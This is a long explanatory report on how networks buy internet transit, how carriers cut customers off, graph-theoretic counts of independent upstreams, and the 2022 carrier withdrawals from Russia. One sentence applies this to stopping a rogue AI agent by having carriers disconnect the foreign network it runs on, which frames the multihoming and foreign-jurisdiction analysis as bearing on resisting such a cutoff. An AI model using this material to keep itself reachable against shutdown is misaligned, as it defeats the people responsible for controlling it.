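# Multiple upstream carriers and foreign jurisdiction as defenses against being cut off from the internet

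## How networks buy connectivity and how carriers withdraw it

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that carry one another's traffic by agreement. Internet providers, universities, banks and hosting companies all run their own. No network has cables to all the others, so almost every one pays a few larger networks, called carriers, to reach the rest. A carrier may stop serving a customer because a court orders it to, because sanctions make the customer a legal risk, or because it no longer wants the business. Whether the customer then loses access to the internet depends on what other connections it has and who is willing to sell it new ones.

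### Networks, routes and money

Engineers call each of these networks an autonomous system (AS) because it is under one management, has its own number, and decides how to route its traffic. Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, counted about 77,900 of them in the routing table for IPv4, the older of the internet's two address formats. About 66,500 are at the edge and handle only their own traffic, while the other 11,400 also carry traffic for other networks.

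Networks learn how to reach each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces its blocks of addresses to its neighbors, the neighbors that accept the announcement may pass it on to theirs, and traffic flows back along the same chain. As Huston describes it, a router stores the routes that each neighbor has offered and uses the best one. When a neighbor withdraws a route, the router looks for another among those it has stored, switches to it and announces the change. It passes the withdrawal on only if it finds none. This happens automatically, usually within seconds or minutes, so a network that already has a second supplier can stay connected after losing the first with little or no human effort.

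*2016 Survey of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Frigino, 2016) describes two commercial forms of link between networks, transit and peering. In transit, one network pays another, called its upstream, to carry its traffic to and from the whole internet. A buyer with one upstream is single-homed, and a buyer with two or more is multihomed. In peering, two networks exchange traffic only for themselves and their own customers, usually without payment. *Resilience of the Internet Interconnection Ecosystem* (Hall, Anderson and colleagues) points out that no network can peer with every other network in the world. Networks therefore buy transit to reach the rest.

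Much peering takes place at internet exchange points, facilities where many networks connect. The London Internet Exchange (LINX), for example, serves operators that together hold more than 950 AS numbers and spans sixteen data centers in the city, according to Data Center Dynamics' *London Internet Exchange disconnects Megafon and Rostelecom*.

Tier-1 carriers, at the top of the hierarchy, reach the whole internet by peering alone and buy transit from nobody. DrPeering's test, in *What is a "Tier 1 ISP"?*, is whether a carrier pays anyone to reach any destination. This is hard to apply from outside because carriers keep paid peering deals private. Bhatia (2026), in *Fascinating history of transit-free tier 1 networks*, therefore uses Wikipedia's list and the connections visible in routing data, and counts fourteen carriers for August 2026. They include American, Swedish, Japanese, German,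 French, Italian, Spanish and Indian companies, but none from Russia or mainland China. A list that Bensley (2026), in *History of Tier 1 Networks*, posted in April has sixteen. The two extra carriers are Cogent and Hurricane Electric, both American.

Cogent's status as a Tier 1 network, one that buys no transit, is disputed. Wikipedia's editors removed it from their list in April 2017 because it lacked routes to Hurricane Electric in IPv6, the newer address format. If a carrier that buys no transit can't agree to exchange traffic with another large carrier, it has no alternative route, and customers who connect only through it lack one too.

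### A small invented network

An example with five invented networks shows how this fits together. Host is a hosting company, Alder and Birch are regional carriers, and North and South are tier-1 carriers.

| Link | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Host–Alder | Host buys transit from Alder |
| Host–Birch | Host buys transit from Birch |
| Alder–North | Alder buys transit from North |
| Birch–South | Birch buys transit from South |
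| Alder–Birch | The two peer at an exchange point |
| North–South | The two peer directly |

Suppose every other network on the internet buys transit, directly or through intermediaries, from North, South or both. Host's addresses then spread by two routes. Alder announces them to North, Birch announces them to South, and North and South each pass these announcements on to their customers and each other.

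Money moves along only part of this chain. Host pays Alder and Alder pays North, but North has no contract with Host. Hall and colleagues trace a similar chain of six networks to explain why a customer cannot hold a distant carrier to account for bad service. In their chain, the networks on each side pay their own providers, but no payment crosses the peering link in the middle. The lack of a direct contract also constrains anyone who wants to cut Host off. North has no contract with Host to end, but it can end Alder's contract, press Alder to drop Host, or filter Host's routes.

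Routes follow what engineers call the valley-free rule. A network may announce its own routes and its customers' routes to everyone, but it passes routes learned from a peer or provider only to its customers. *RFC 9234*, by Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, put the rule into an internet standard. The motive is mostly commercial, since if Host relayed traffic between Alder and Birch, it would pay both of them for traffic that wasn't its own. *Internet Routing Resilience to Failures*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2007), describes every permitted path as an optional climb from customer to provider, then at most one peering link, then an optional descent from provider to customer. A path that descends to a customer and climbs out again is a valley. Customers sometimes create one by mistake, and *Valley-Free Routing* (2018), an article for network engineers, recommends that providers filter out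 such routes when a shared customer sends them.

If North ends Alder's transit, two unbroken chains of cable still lead from Alder to South, one through Birch and the other through Host and then Birch, but Alder cannot use either. Birch does not pass South's routes to Alder because it learned them from a provider and Alder is only a peer. Host does not pass them on either, because it learned them from Birch, one of its providers, and Alder is another. Alder can reach only Host, Birch and the customers of all three networks. As Wu and colleagues write, "physical connectivity does not imply reachability." Host can still reach everything through Birch.

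The rule is a policy, though, and a new contract can change what it permits. Birch could sell Alder transit over their existing cable, and the missing routes would appear once Birch changed its router settings. Operators can also add physical connections quickly. Hall and colleagues recall that in the hours after the attacks of 11 September 2001, internet providers created extra routes by running fibers across the shared buildings that house their equipment. A cutoff therefore lasts only until a network that can carry the traffic agrees to take the customer.

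### Four acts under one name

Press reports use "disconnecting" for at least four different things a carrier or exchange can do, and they differ enormously in effect.

The mildest way for a carrier to withdraw connectivity is to refuse new sales. The host keeps its existing links, so its service doesn't change immediately. But it can't buy more capacity from that carrier or turn to it when another supplier leaves, so the refusal matters mainly if the host later loses other suppliers.

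A transit cutoff, the ending of a transit contract, removes a working route. (People in the industry also call this "depeering", which strictly means the ending of peering.) If Alder drops Host, Alder stops announcing Host's addresses to North and stops supplying Host with routes to the rest of the world. Host still has transit through Birch. Even Alder's customers can still reach Host, because Birch announces Host's addresses to Alder across their peering link. Alder loses the revenue from Host but still exchanges traffic with it through Birch. This is why *Russia and the Global Internet* (ThousandEyes, 2022) could report during the carriers' withdrawals from Russia that no single transit provider would disconnect the country by cutting ties with its networks.

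When an exchange point closes a network's port, the network loses the peering that ran across the exchange's shared equipment. It keeps any transit bought elsewhere and any private cables to individual peers. If the exchange closed Alder's port, no network would become unreachable, but traffic between Alder and Birch would travel up to North, across to South and down again, and both would pay their upstreams to carry traffic they used to exchange free. LINX disconnected two Russian operators, Rostelecom and MegaFon, in March 2022. Data Center Dynamics reported Rostelecom's reply that it had alternative routes. A network that relied on the exchange for all its connections would be cut off.

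In route refusal, unlike the other three methods, a carrier declines to accept or pass on a network's routes even when they arrive through another network. The standard by Azimov and colleagues allows this, since any recipient may apply a policy that narrows the routes it accepts. Carriers already run similar filters for ordinary reasons. Bhatia describes "peer lock", in which large networks that connect directly drop each other's routes when these arrive on other paths. The same kind of filter can block the routes of a customer's customer.

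Suppose North refuses Host's routes from both Alder and South. Any network that buys only from North now has no path to Host. Host's packets can still reach that network through Birch and South, but North has no route for the replies, so the two cannot communicate. South's customers notice no difference. If South adopts the same filter, Host can exchange traffic only with Alder, Birch and their customers, even though both of its transit contracts are in force and it has paid every bill. Adding ten more upstreams beneath North and South would not help. Of the four acts, only route refusal can defeat multihoming without the consent of the upstreams that Host pays. It also requires more of the carriers that use it, since each must filter a network it has no dealings with, and both must do so for the effect to be close to complete.

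### Choice and compulsion

A carrier may withdraw service by choice or because the law requires it to, and the reason determines how many carriers will act together.

A court can force carriers to disconnect a customer. In June 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, asked a court to stop Pricewert, a hosting company that traded as 3FN. In its *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found good cause to believe that the company distributed child pornography, spyware and viruses and hosted servers that controlled networks of hijacked computers. The court ordered the company's upstreams to cut off its internet connectivity immediately, without warning it, and to suspend the addresses they had assigned to it, which a host cannot take to another supplier. Data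 centers also had to disconnect the company's machines. Any supplier that learned of the order and kept serving 3FN would itself come under the order's prohibitions. The court issued a preliminary injunction on 15 June, and by May 2010 it had appointed a receiver to liquidate the company's assets (FTC, 2010).

According to the FTC's evidence, the people who ran 3FN lived outside the United States and worked through maildrops and shell companies. The court could still cut off 3FN because it had jurisdiction over the American data centers and carriers that the host depended on. If those suppliers had also been foreign, the order would have had little direct effect on them. The location of a network's upstream providers can therefore matter more in a legal cutoff than the location of the customer.

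Lumen, a large American carrier, presented its departure from Russia in March 2022 as its own choice, saying it had "decided to disconnect the network due to increased security risk" (Krebs on Security, 2022). Other cases fall between choice and compulsion. *Rebuilding Trust* (Internet Society, 2022) records that LINX acted after taking legal advice on sanctions, and that Cogent cited both sanctions and security threats. No court had ordered either of them to disconnect a particular network. They judged what the law might require and the risks of staying, and a carrier in a country without those sanctions would have had different risks to weigh.

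Governments can also require carriers to refuse connections. On 30 April 2026, the American telecommunications regulator, the FCC, opened a rulemaking on whether to bar carriers from interconnecting with companies on its Covered List unless those companies obtain FCC authorization (FCC, 2026). The list names suppliers that the FCC regards as security threats. The ban would bind only carriers under American jurisdiction, and carriers elsewhere could still decide for themselves.

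### Judging whether a cutoff worked

A cutoff can leave a network in one of three states, and only the first is properly called "disconnected." The network may be unreachable, as when Alder and Birch both drop Host, nobody replaces them, and Host can't exchange traffic with anyone outside. It may be partly reachable, as when North refuses Host's routes and South does not, or when Host loses all transit but keeps a few peers. Or it may remain reachable from everywhere but become slower and more expensive to reach, as when Alder leaves and all of Host's traffic has to go through Birch.

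BGP messages contain no information about capacity, as Hall and colleagues explain, so when a path fails, routers move traffic to a surviving one whether or not it has room. If it doesn't, web pages load slowly, and voice calls and streaming video may stop working, even though every destination still counts as reachable. Operators plan spare capacity for ordinary growth and daily variation, but seldom for the sudden loss of a large carrier.

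When a cutoff is partial, the useful measure is residual reachability, the share of the internet that a network can still exchange traffic with. This share depends on what one counts. Hall and colleagues imagine 10% of destinations being cut off from the internet. If those destinations mostly exchange traffic with each other, the remaining 90% will be barely affected, but if they account for much of everyone else's traffic, the damage is serious. The effect also depends on what the network is used for. Losing half its audience is a disaster for a video service, whereas a server that exchanges short messages with a few machines may need very little of the internet to keep working.

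Outsiders also struggle to predict the outcome. Hall and colleagues note that there is no map of who connects to whom on what terms, and a probe reveals the path that traffic takes today but very little about the path it would take if that one failed. Some backup links therefore stay invisible until somebody needs them. Observers can also overestimate a visible upstream, which may provide only a small part of the connectivity an upstream normally would. Bhatia found a China Telecom network that appears in routing data as a customer of the Swedish carrier Arelion, but it had marked the route he examined so that Arelion would not announce it to peers in Europe, North America or Asia.

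It is uncertain how many independent upstreams a network needs, and in which countries, before voluntary withdrawal no longer isolates it. Upstreams are independent if they share no carrier further up whose withdrawal would disable them together. If Birch bought its transit from North instead of South, Host would still have two contracts and two cables, but North could isolate it almost completely by dropping Alder and Birch. Using different tier-1 carriers at the top would remove that weakness, but one government's sanctions or one public scandal could still lead both carriers to withdraw at once. The same uncertainty applies to stopping a rogue AI agent, an AI system that keeps running and acting without the authorization of anyone responsible for it, by asking carriers to cut off the foreign network it runs on.

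## Graph theory and simulation: how many upstreams are independent

A network with four transit contracts may depend on four carriers, on two, or on one. To find out, an analyst traces each contract upward from the network to its upstream, then to that carrier's own upstream, and so on to a tier-1 carrier. Each chain is an upward path, and the number of independent upstreams is the largest number of upward paths that share no carrier. This number equals the size of the minimum cut, the smallest set of carriers that someone trying to cut the network off would need to remove to break every upward path.

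### Contracts, paths and cuts

Suppose that Host, the invented hosting company that buys transit from Alder and Birch, also signs contracts with Cedar, which buys transit only from North, and Elm, which buys only from South. Any three of Host's four upstreams could now drop it without isolating it. But Alder and Cedar both depend on North, and Birch and Elm both depend on South. If North and South stop serving those four regional carriers, Host can reach only the four and their customers. Host's minimum cut is two, so it has two independent upstreams.

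If Host signed a fifth contract with another customer of North, the count would stay at two. If it instead signed with a carrier that buys from a third tier-1 carrier, the count would rise to three, provided that North and South still accept Host's routes from their peers.

Most published studies count links rather than carriers, because they are about failures and cable cuts. The link count can be higher than the carrier count. Host has four upward paths that share no link, so an accident would have to break four links to isolate it, but a campaign to cut it off would have to persuade only two companies. The link count is never lower, because removing the carrier at the upper end of each broken link has at least the same effect as breaking the link. The figures below therefore tend to understate how many networks one carrier's decision could cut off.

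In an ordinary graph, the largest number of separate paths between two points that aren't direct neighbors equals the minimum cut, and computers find both quickly. Under the valley-free rule, however, a customer does not relay traffic between its providers. Erlebach, Moonen and colleagues explain in *Connectivity Measures for Internet Topologies on the Level of Autonomous Systems* that the minimum cut between two networks can then be up to twice the number of separate permitted paths. Computing either number is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every large graph. Their exact algorithms still worked on maps of realistic size, up to 11,000 networks and 30,000 links.

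They regard the minimum cut, rather than the number of separate paths, as the natural measure of robustness, because routers look for a surviving path by themselves. The number of separate paths matters more to someone who sends copies of the same data along several paths at once. They suggest that a network choosing its upstreams could compute the minimum cut that each combination would give between itself and the networks with which it exchanges the most traffic.

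The calculation is simpler if the question is only whether a network can reach the internet as a whole. Tier-1 carriers reach everyone, so a network that can reach any of them through its providers can reach everyone too. Wu and colleagues therefore delete all peering links from their map, make each customer link run only from customer to provider, and let traffic pass both ways between networks under common ownership. They then count the separate paths from a network to the tier-1 carriers. The ordinary fast method works again on this reduced map.

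Alder has a second physical path upstream, through its peer Birch to South, but cannot use it under the rule, so its minimum cut is one.

Early research on the internet's robustness treated every cable as open to all traffic. It found that the network held together until more than 95% of its members had failed at random, but broke up quickly when the best-connected ones were removed. In *Internet resiliency to attacks and failures under BGP policy routing*, Dolev, Jamin and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis with routing restrictions included. They found that random failures did only slightly more harm than in the earlier research, but targeted removal did much more. A withdrawal led by the largest carriers looks more like targeted removal than random failure.

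### How many networks hang on one link

Wu and colleagues measured this for the internet of 2007. They collected routing data from March and April, as seen from 483 networks, and inferred which networks were customers of which others. They set aside the 21,226 networks that carried only their own traffic, which left 4,427 transit networks and about 26,000 links. Then they deleted links, one at a time or in groups, and recomputed every path that the valley-free rule allows.

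Of the 4,418 transit networks below the top tier, 703 (15.9%) had a minimum cut of one even if every cable could carry any traffic. With the rule in force, the number rose to 958 (21.7%). The additional 255 networks, about 6%, were in Alder's position, with a second physical path to the top tier that the rule kept them from using. Wu and colleagues then added back the small networks they had set aside, just over a third of which had a single provider. At least 32.4% of all networks were vulnerable to the loss of one link between a customer and its provider. Each of these networks could have lost its connection to every tier-1 carrier if one contract had ended.

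Losing a shared link does not necessarily isolate the networks behind it. When Wu and colleagues simulated the failure of each of the twenty links on which the most transit networks jointly depended, an average of 73% of the connections between the networks behind the link and all other transit networks disappeared. The remaining 27% survived, mostly over peering and other links lower in the network hierarchy.

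Maps inferred from routing data miss many links, and Wu and colleagues tested how much this affected their results. Adding 10,847 links that another research group had found changed the number of vulnerable transit networks from 958 to 956. This is only partly reassuring, because about three quarters of the new links were peering links, which the calculation ignores by design. Relabeling 8,000 doubtful peering links as customer links, which creates new upstream paths, lowered the number to about 849. The result is fairly stable, but it depends somewhat on guesses about which links are customer links.

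Their simulated disaster in New York City is closer to a political withdrawal because it removed 268 networks and 106 links at once. Most of the damage fell on twelve networks elsewhere. One, in South Africa, lost both its providers because both links ran through New York, leaving it with only two peers. The other eleven, all in one European country, had no peers and lost all connectivity.

Little had changed by 2011. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2011), in *How resilient are individual ASes against AS-level link failures?*, found that 29.9% of networks were vulnerable to one link failure somewhere above them, including the 23.6% that had only one provider. The other 6.3% had at least two providers, but each network's upward paths all ran through a single link. About one multihomed network in twelve therefore still had a single point of failure.

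Later evidence suggests that dependence on one carrier remains common. *No Easy Way Out*, an anonymous draft from a 2024 workshop, lists about 43,000 networks, more than half of the total, that seem to depend entirely on another network, based on IPv4 routing data. In 28% of the dependencies, the critical carrier was not a direct neighbor of the network that relied on it, so the two may have no contract with each other.

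Routing data shows only the routes in use, so the draft supplements it with an experiment that approximates a small, harmless cutoff. The researchers announced a block of test addresses with the upstream's own AS number in the route. The upstream's routers treated this as a loop and rejected the route, so the upstream could no longer carry traffic to those addresses. If the provider behind it also lost contact with them, that provider had no other way out.

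The researchers tested 247 large consumer providers in 163 countries and confirmed that 70% had a single route to the rest of the internet. They had picked providers that already looked dependent in routing data, so the figure doesn't describe large providers in general, but it shows that even a large provider can lack a backup. They suspect that a spare connection big enough for millions of users costs too much to keep idle. Italy's largest provider, TIM, had only one upstream, its own subsidiary Sparkle. Sparkle's failure in 2023 affected a third of the country's users for nearly five hours.

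### The Cogent and Level 3 split

All these counts assume that reaching one tier-1 carrier is enough. It is enough only while the tier-1 carriers exchange traffic with one another.

Wu and colleagues simulated the end of peering between each pair of nine tier-1 carriers. A network was at risk if all its upward paths led to the same tier-1 carrier, however many contracts it held. Such customers on opposite sides of a split lost 94% of the connections between them. For Cogent and Level 3, the loss was 100% when the simulation left out the small networks at the edge. Few networks were at risk, though. Counting small ones, Cogent had 193 such customers and Level 3 had 162. A customer with a path to a second tier-1 carrier kept its access to both sides.

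These two carriers had split in October 2005. Level 3 held that their peering arrangement no longer met its conditions, and it disconnected Cogent from the morning of 5 October until the evening of 7 October. Popescu and Underwood (2005) monitored the routing tables during the split for Renesys, a company that tracked internet routing, and reported the results in *D(3)peered*. Cogent lost 5,081 routes that it had received from Level 3, and Level 3 lost 2,322 from Cogent. At the time, 119 networks depended wholly on Cogent and 121 wholly on Level 3. The split affected about 1% of the world's networks, and 4.3% of all address blocks were on one side or the other.

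As in the simulation, the damage was severe for a small group and slight for everyone else. The simulation could not reproduce how networks restored their connections. Within those two and a half days, 1,298 address blocks behind Level 3 regained contact with Cogent, about a quarter of those that had lost it. More than half of them belonged to Road Runner, an American broadband provider, which obtained a new transit path through AOL and the carrier Verio. Only 142 blocks behind Cogent, about 6% of those cut off, regained contact with Level 3. Some routes also passed between the two sides by mistake, when customers of both relayed routes they should not have passed on and their providers failed to filter them out. Popescu and Underwood counted about 170 address blocks in these leaks.

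Either company could have ended the outage alone. According to a message sent at the time to the network operators' mailing list NANOG, Level 3 could peer again or Cogent could buy transit, and each was waiting for the other's customers to complain loudly enough. BTW Media reports that on 28 October they agreed to peer for free under certain traffic conditions, with payments if either side missed them and a procedure to protect customers if the arrangement ended.

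Years later, on the same list, some engineers argued that only customers with several providers had been safe in such disputes. Michael Dillon disagreed, pointing out that many regional carriers bought enough transit to shield their customers as well. A network with one contract could therefore keep full access during the split if its upstream had paths to both sides, though it would still go offline if that upstream dropped it. Even with three contracts, a network could lose access to part of the internet if all three led to Cogent.

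### A flatter internet

Since 2007, large networks have built so many direct connections to one another that much traffic no longer passes through tier-1 carriers, a change engineers call flattening. It could make a transit cutoff less effective, since a network with enough peers might manage without transit.

*Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet* (Arnold, He and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of this called hierarchy-free reachability. Todd Arnold explains the method in APNIC's *Unpacking a flattened Internet* (2020). On a map of the internet, a network announces its addresses, and the announcement spreads under the usual rules, except that it may not pass through the network's own transit providers, any tier-1 carrier, or any of the large carriers just below them (tier-2 in the paper). The measure is the number of networks that still receive the announcement. In the five-network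 example, Host would score zero because it has only providers. Alder would score two, for Birch and Host, if Birch is too small to count as tier-2.

Routing data alone doesn't show most peering, so the researchers also sent test traffic from rented machines inside four cloud companies. This raised the number of Google's visible neighbors in their map from 818 to 7,757. A transit cutoff would be an inconvenience for companies like these. Without the large carriers, Google could still reach 86.9% of the internet's networks, Microsoft 84.6%, IBM 82.2% and Amazon 75.0%. Without just its own transit providers, Google would lose contact with only 174 networks.

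Only 8,374 of about 69,500 networks had hierarchy-free reachability to at least 1,000 others, so nearly nine in ten could reach less than 1.5% of the internet this way. The true figures are probably higher, because nobody had machines to measure from inside all the smaller networks, and routing data may miss up to 90% of peering at the edge. Even so, a typical hosting company's reachability would be much closer to Host's than to Google's.

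A company could try to build such reachability by joining exchange points. Many exchanges run a route server, which lets a member swap routes with all other participating members at once. The blogger benjojo calculated that a network using only the route servers at more than 100 exchanges, without buying transit, would learn routes to a little over half of the IPv4 address blocks and about 60% of the IPv6 ones. Joining that many exchanges is a large undertaking, and the first few supply most of the routes. For traffic to flow both ways, the other members would also have to accept the network's routes.

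Counts of networks can also mislead here. Microsoft told Arnold and colleagues that it had roughly ten times as many peers through route servers as direct peers, yet the route-server peers handled only 18% of its traffic. Hierarchy-free reachability is also calculated as if every peer stays connected, but an exchange that closes a network's port, as the London exchange did to two Russian operators, removes many peers at once.

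### Two models of withdrawal

The minimum cut gives the number of carriers that must withdraw, but not how likely they are to do so. The two models below are the author's own illustrations, and their numbers are assumed, not measured.

In the first model, a network comes under pressure, such as sanctions or a scandal, and each of its upstreams withdraws with probability 0.8. If the upstreams decide independently, the probability that all *n* withdraw is 0.8ⁿ. If they all respond to one shared trigger, it stays at 0.8 however many there are. In the table's middle case, a shared trigger makes every upstream withdraw with probability 0.5, and otherwise each withdraws independently with probability 0.6, so the overall probability for any single upstream is still 0.8.

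| Upstreams | All decide independently | Partly shared trigger | Fully shared trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Eight upstreams offer real protection if they decide independently whether to drop a customer. But if their decisions partly depend on a shared trigger, the risk of being cut off can't fall below 0.5, and most of the benefit comes from the first few contracts.

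Now suppose the network adds one upstream from a second group, for instance in a country without the sanctions, and this group withdraws with probability 0.1. If the two groups act independently, the chance of losing every upstream is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, even if all the upstreams in the first group withdraw together. The network would need twelve fully independent upstreams of the first kind to do as well without the second group.

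This result assumes that the second group doesn't react to the first. If the first group's departure raised the second group's probability of leaving from 0.1 to 0.4, the chance of isolation would be 0.32. An analyst therefore learns more from knowing which carriers act together than from counting contracts.

The second model lets a host replace an upstream it loses, as some sanctioned hosts have done. Suppose that a network signs one new upstream a month on average, at random times, and that each lasts three months on average before it withdraws. The network then has three upstreams on average. The number it has at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent random arrivals, so the probability of having none is *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. Periods with no upstream would last a month on average and begin about once every twenty months.

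All of that 5% comes from irregular timing. A network that signed a contract on the first of every month, each for exactly three months, would never go dark. If upstreams leave after one month instead of three, the network is dark 37% of the time instead of 5%.

The speed of replacement in an emergency matters just as much. If a network that has lost all its upstreams can find a new one in two days rather than a month, it is offline only about 0.3% of the time. Some of the networks caught in the 2005 split found new paths about that quickly, though they were respectable companies that carriers were glad to help. If one event makes all the upstreams leave together, the wait for a new one is the same whether the network had three or thirty, so extra contracts don't shorten the outage.

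### What the maps leave out

Dolev and colleagues expected that hidden backup links would make the internet more robust than their results suggested. The experiments in *No Easy Way Out* are some evidence against there being many such links, at least among consumer providers that already look dependent. In IPv4, they confirmed only one alternative path, although nearly a third of the tests were inconclusive.

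Two carriers with no common upstream may still rent space in the same building or use cables that come ashore on the same beach. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, examined 68 undersea cable systems on twelve intercontinental routes. Depending on the route, 31% to 100% of cable pairs had landing points within the same 25-kilometer zone. They also compared the buildings that 47 large operators list as interconnection sites, and found 153 pairs of operators with equipment at a single campus in Marseille. They were concerned with accidents, and a shared address doesn't prove that a particular customer's traffic passes through it. But a building's owner or the government with jurisdiction over it could order equipment there disconnected, which could affect several nominally independent carriers at once.

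Capacity is harder to judge from outside. Wu and colleagues had no traffic figures, so they used the number of paths crossing each link as a substitute. When two tier-1 carriers stopped peering in their simulation, the link that took on the most extra paths carried 61% more paths than before on average, and 237% more in the worst case. They also simulated failures of the twenty busiest links outside tier-1 peering. Eighteen of those failures cut nobody off, but in the worst case a single link took on 77% of the displaced paths.

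Real contracts also vary more than the labels "customer" and "peer" suggest. Cogent and Sprint, both tier-1 carriers in the 2007 study, did not peer directly, and Verio carried traffic between their customers. Wu and colleagues knew of this arrangement and entered it by hand. Other such arrangements are confidential, and an analyst who doesn't know about them will wrongly predict that some networks would be cut off from each other.

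The largest omission in these simulations is how carriers react to each other. When a link disappears, every surviving carrier keeps serving the same customers on the same terms. A real carrier that sees its competitors leave may take the abandoned customer at a higher price, or it may decide that the customer has become too dangerous to keep. A map of existing links doesn't show which it will do, and in the first model above, that choice accounts for the whole difference between a risk of 0.08 and one of 0.32.

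## What carriers announced and what they disconnected in Russia in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, carriers had to decide whether to cut off Russian networks, a choice the simulations leave out. Between 4 and 11 March, the American carriers Cogent and Lumen and the London exchange LINX announced that they were ending service to Russian networks, as Ukraine's government had been urging. These announcements are a poor guide to which links actually ended. Two large Russian operators lost their Cogent connections within minutes of its deadline, but Rostelecom, the state telecoms company, still had routes through both Cogent and Lumen four days later.

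### Cogent's deadline

On 3 March Cogent emailed its Russian customers that it would end all their services at 17:00 GMT the next day, citing economic sanctions and the uncertain security situation. Doug Madory, who directs internet analysis at the network monitoring company Kentik, quoted the email in *Updated: Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia* (2022) and tracked what followed. Cogent said it would take back its ports and any internet addresses it had assigned, and would switch off equipment that customers kept in its data centers. Small customers using Cogent's addresses would have to renumber their machines, but national operators have their own address blocks and needed only another route.

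Four of Russia's largest operators bought transit from Cogent: Rostelecom and Transtelecom, which run the country's two national fiber networks, and the mobile operators MegaFon and VEON. VEON and Transtelecom lost the service at 17:05 UTC, five minutes after the deadline. Rostelecom and MegaFon were still using it on 7 March. Kentik estimated that Rostelecom was Cogent's largest customer in Russia, and Madory expected Cogent to drop out of the top ten carriers serving the Russian market once it lost Rostelecom and MegaFon.

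People who relied only on the email misjudged what Cogent had disconnected. About four hours after the deadline, for example, Kohmanyuk (2022) wrote to a mailing list for RIPE, the community around the European internet registry, that Cogent had disconnected every circuit serving its customers in Russia. Kohmanyuk also pointed out that no sanctions yet applied to Russian telecoms operators, so American law had not compelled Cogent to act.

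Cogent's chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, told Reuters on 4 March that some Russian clients, whom he did not name, had asked for extensions and that the company was trying to accommodate them. An extension might explain why Rostelecom and MegaFon still had service on 7 March, but Madory told reporters on 11 March that both American carriers were still selling to Russian operators.

His remark appears in MLex's *Russia remains connected to global Internet even as companies halt direct sales* (2022), which also reports a Cogent spokeswoman's statement that the decision did not cover VEON because its headquarters were in Amsterdam. But VEON was one of the two operators that Kentik had seen lose Cogent a week earlier. Cogent may have reconnected VEON in the meantime or treated the Dutch parent and the Russian network as separate customers, or the spokeswoman may have been mistaken.

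Cogent Communications' *Form 10-Q* (2022), its first-quarter report to American securities regulators, is worded more narrowly than the email. Cogent wrote that it had ended services to customers "linked to Russia and the Russian government", whom it also called "certain Russian customers". These customers had brought in less than 0.3% of the quarter's $149.2 million revenue, or under $450,000.

That sum is small compared with a figure reported the same month for Cogent's revenue from Russia. *Re: Cogent pulled out of Russia based on risk analysis* (Kuhl, 2022) is a reply to a NANOG list message that summarized a video of Schaeffer and put that revenue at only $10 million. If that was a year's revenue, Russia brought in about $2.5 million a quarter, more than five times what the disconnected customers paid. Those customers stopped paying about two thirds of the way through the quarter, but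 the ratio would still be almost four if they had paid for all of it. The comparison is rough because the $10 million is second-hand, the period it covers is not stated, and revenue might exclude customers who had already stopped paying. Still, it suggests that Cogent earned most of its Russian revenue from customers it had not disconnected.

Schaeffer gave security as the main reason throughout. On the day of the deadline, according to the Benton Institute's *Key US provider of Internet to Russia cuts service there*, he said he wanted to stop the Russian government from using Cogent's network for cyberattacks or for propaganda against Ukraine, not to keep ordinary Russians off the internet. Bajak and Ortutay (2022), in *War censorship exposes Putin's leaky internet controls*, report that he later singled out direct connections to servers inside Russia. He denied that "financial considerations"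 had played a part but conceded that the ruble's fall could make bills hard to collect. The 25 March message on the NANOG list gives two reasons: attackers were using the connections more, and the revenue was small.

The security reason doesn't fit well with what Cogent did. Rostelecom, a largely state-owned Russian company, kept its service after Amsterdam-based VEON had lost its own. An attacker on Rostelecom's network could also send traffic to Cogent through a port in Germany as easily as through one in Moscow.

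### Lumen's two statements

Lumen first refused new sales, the mildest of the four acts described earlier. On 7 March it said it had stopped selling new services to companies based in Russia, and to companies elsewhere for delivery in Russia. It had also ended an agreement with one Russian financial institution, withdrawn from bidding for another's business and, as Data Center Dynamics reported, turned down requests from sanctioned Russian entities.

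None of this affected Lumen's existing transit contracts, which mattered more than Cogent's. Madory said Lumen was the largest foreign supplier of transit to Russia, and its customers included Rostelecom, Transtelecom and all three big mobile operators (MTS, MegaFon and VEON). He said Lumen might carry more Russian traffic than before, since some of Cogent's former customers would need another carrier.

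The next day Lumen went further and announced that it was disconnecting its network because of the security risk inside Russia. It described its business there as "extremely small and very limited" (Euronews, 2022), which is hard to reconcile with its position as the largest foreign transit supplier to a country of over 140 million people. Lumen's Q&A for customers helps to explain the description.

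In a version with entries dated 1 May, Lumen wrote that it had disconnected its physical network in Russia "all the way down to the hardware" and provided no services there, including peering. It had no consumer customers in Russia and very few business customers, who would lose their local service. At the end of the same answer, Lumen wrote that it does serve internet providers outside Russia that route traffic into the country. By this accounting, a link that Lumen hands over in Germany does not count as business in Russia, however much Russian traffic it carries.

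The sentence about providers outside Russia could mean only foreign companies that have Russian customers or partners, or it could also include Russian operators that collect their traffic abroad. A Lumen spokesman had confirmed to MLex in March that the company connected to Russian providers mainly in Frankfurt and Stockholm, which supports the broader reading.

Press accounts made the decision sound more drastic than it was. Krebs on Security reported that Lumen would stop routing traffic for organizations based in Russia, which, taken literally, would be route refusal. Neither Lumen nor Cogent had announced that, and Cogent's other customers could still reach VEON after VEON's transit from Cogent ended.

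### Why the handover happens in Frankfurt and Stockholm

Both companies could leave Russia and keep Russian customers because carriers and Russian operators connect their networks outside the country. According to MLex, Western carriers had long been reluctant to place equipment inside Russia. A Russian operator therefore carries its traffic over fiber it owns or rents to a data center in a city such as Frankfurt or Stockholm, where it connects its router to the carrier's. MLex also found that Russian providers could buy the bandwidth through European subsidiaries or third parties. A carrier could then truthfully describe such a sale as European.

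Cogent says in its quarterly report that customers that are themselves networks generally take service in data centers open to many carriers, where connecting a customer requires only a cable across the building. It can install most of these services in less than two weeks. A carrier and a Russian company that both wanted to keep doing business could therefore replace their canceled contract with one for the company's German subsidiary in about that time, and connect the new service to the same router.

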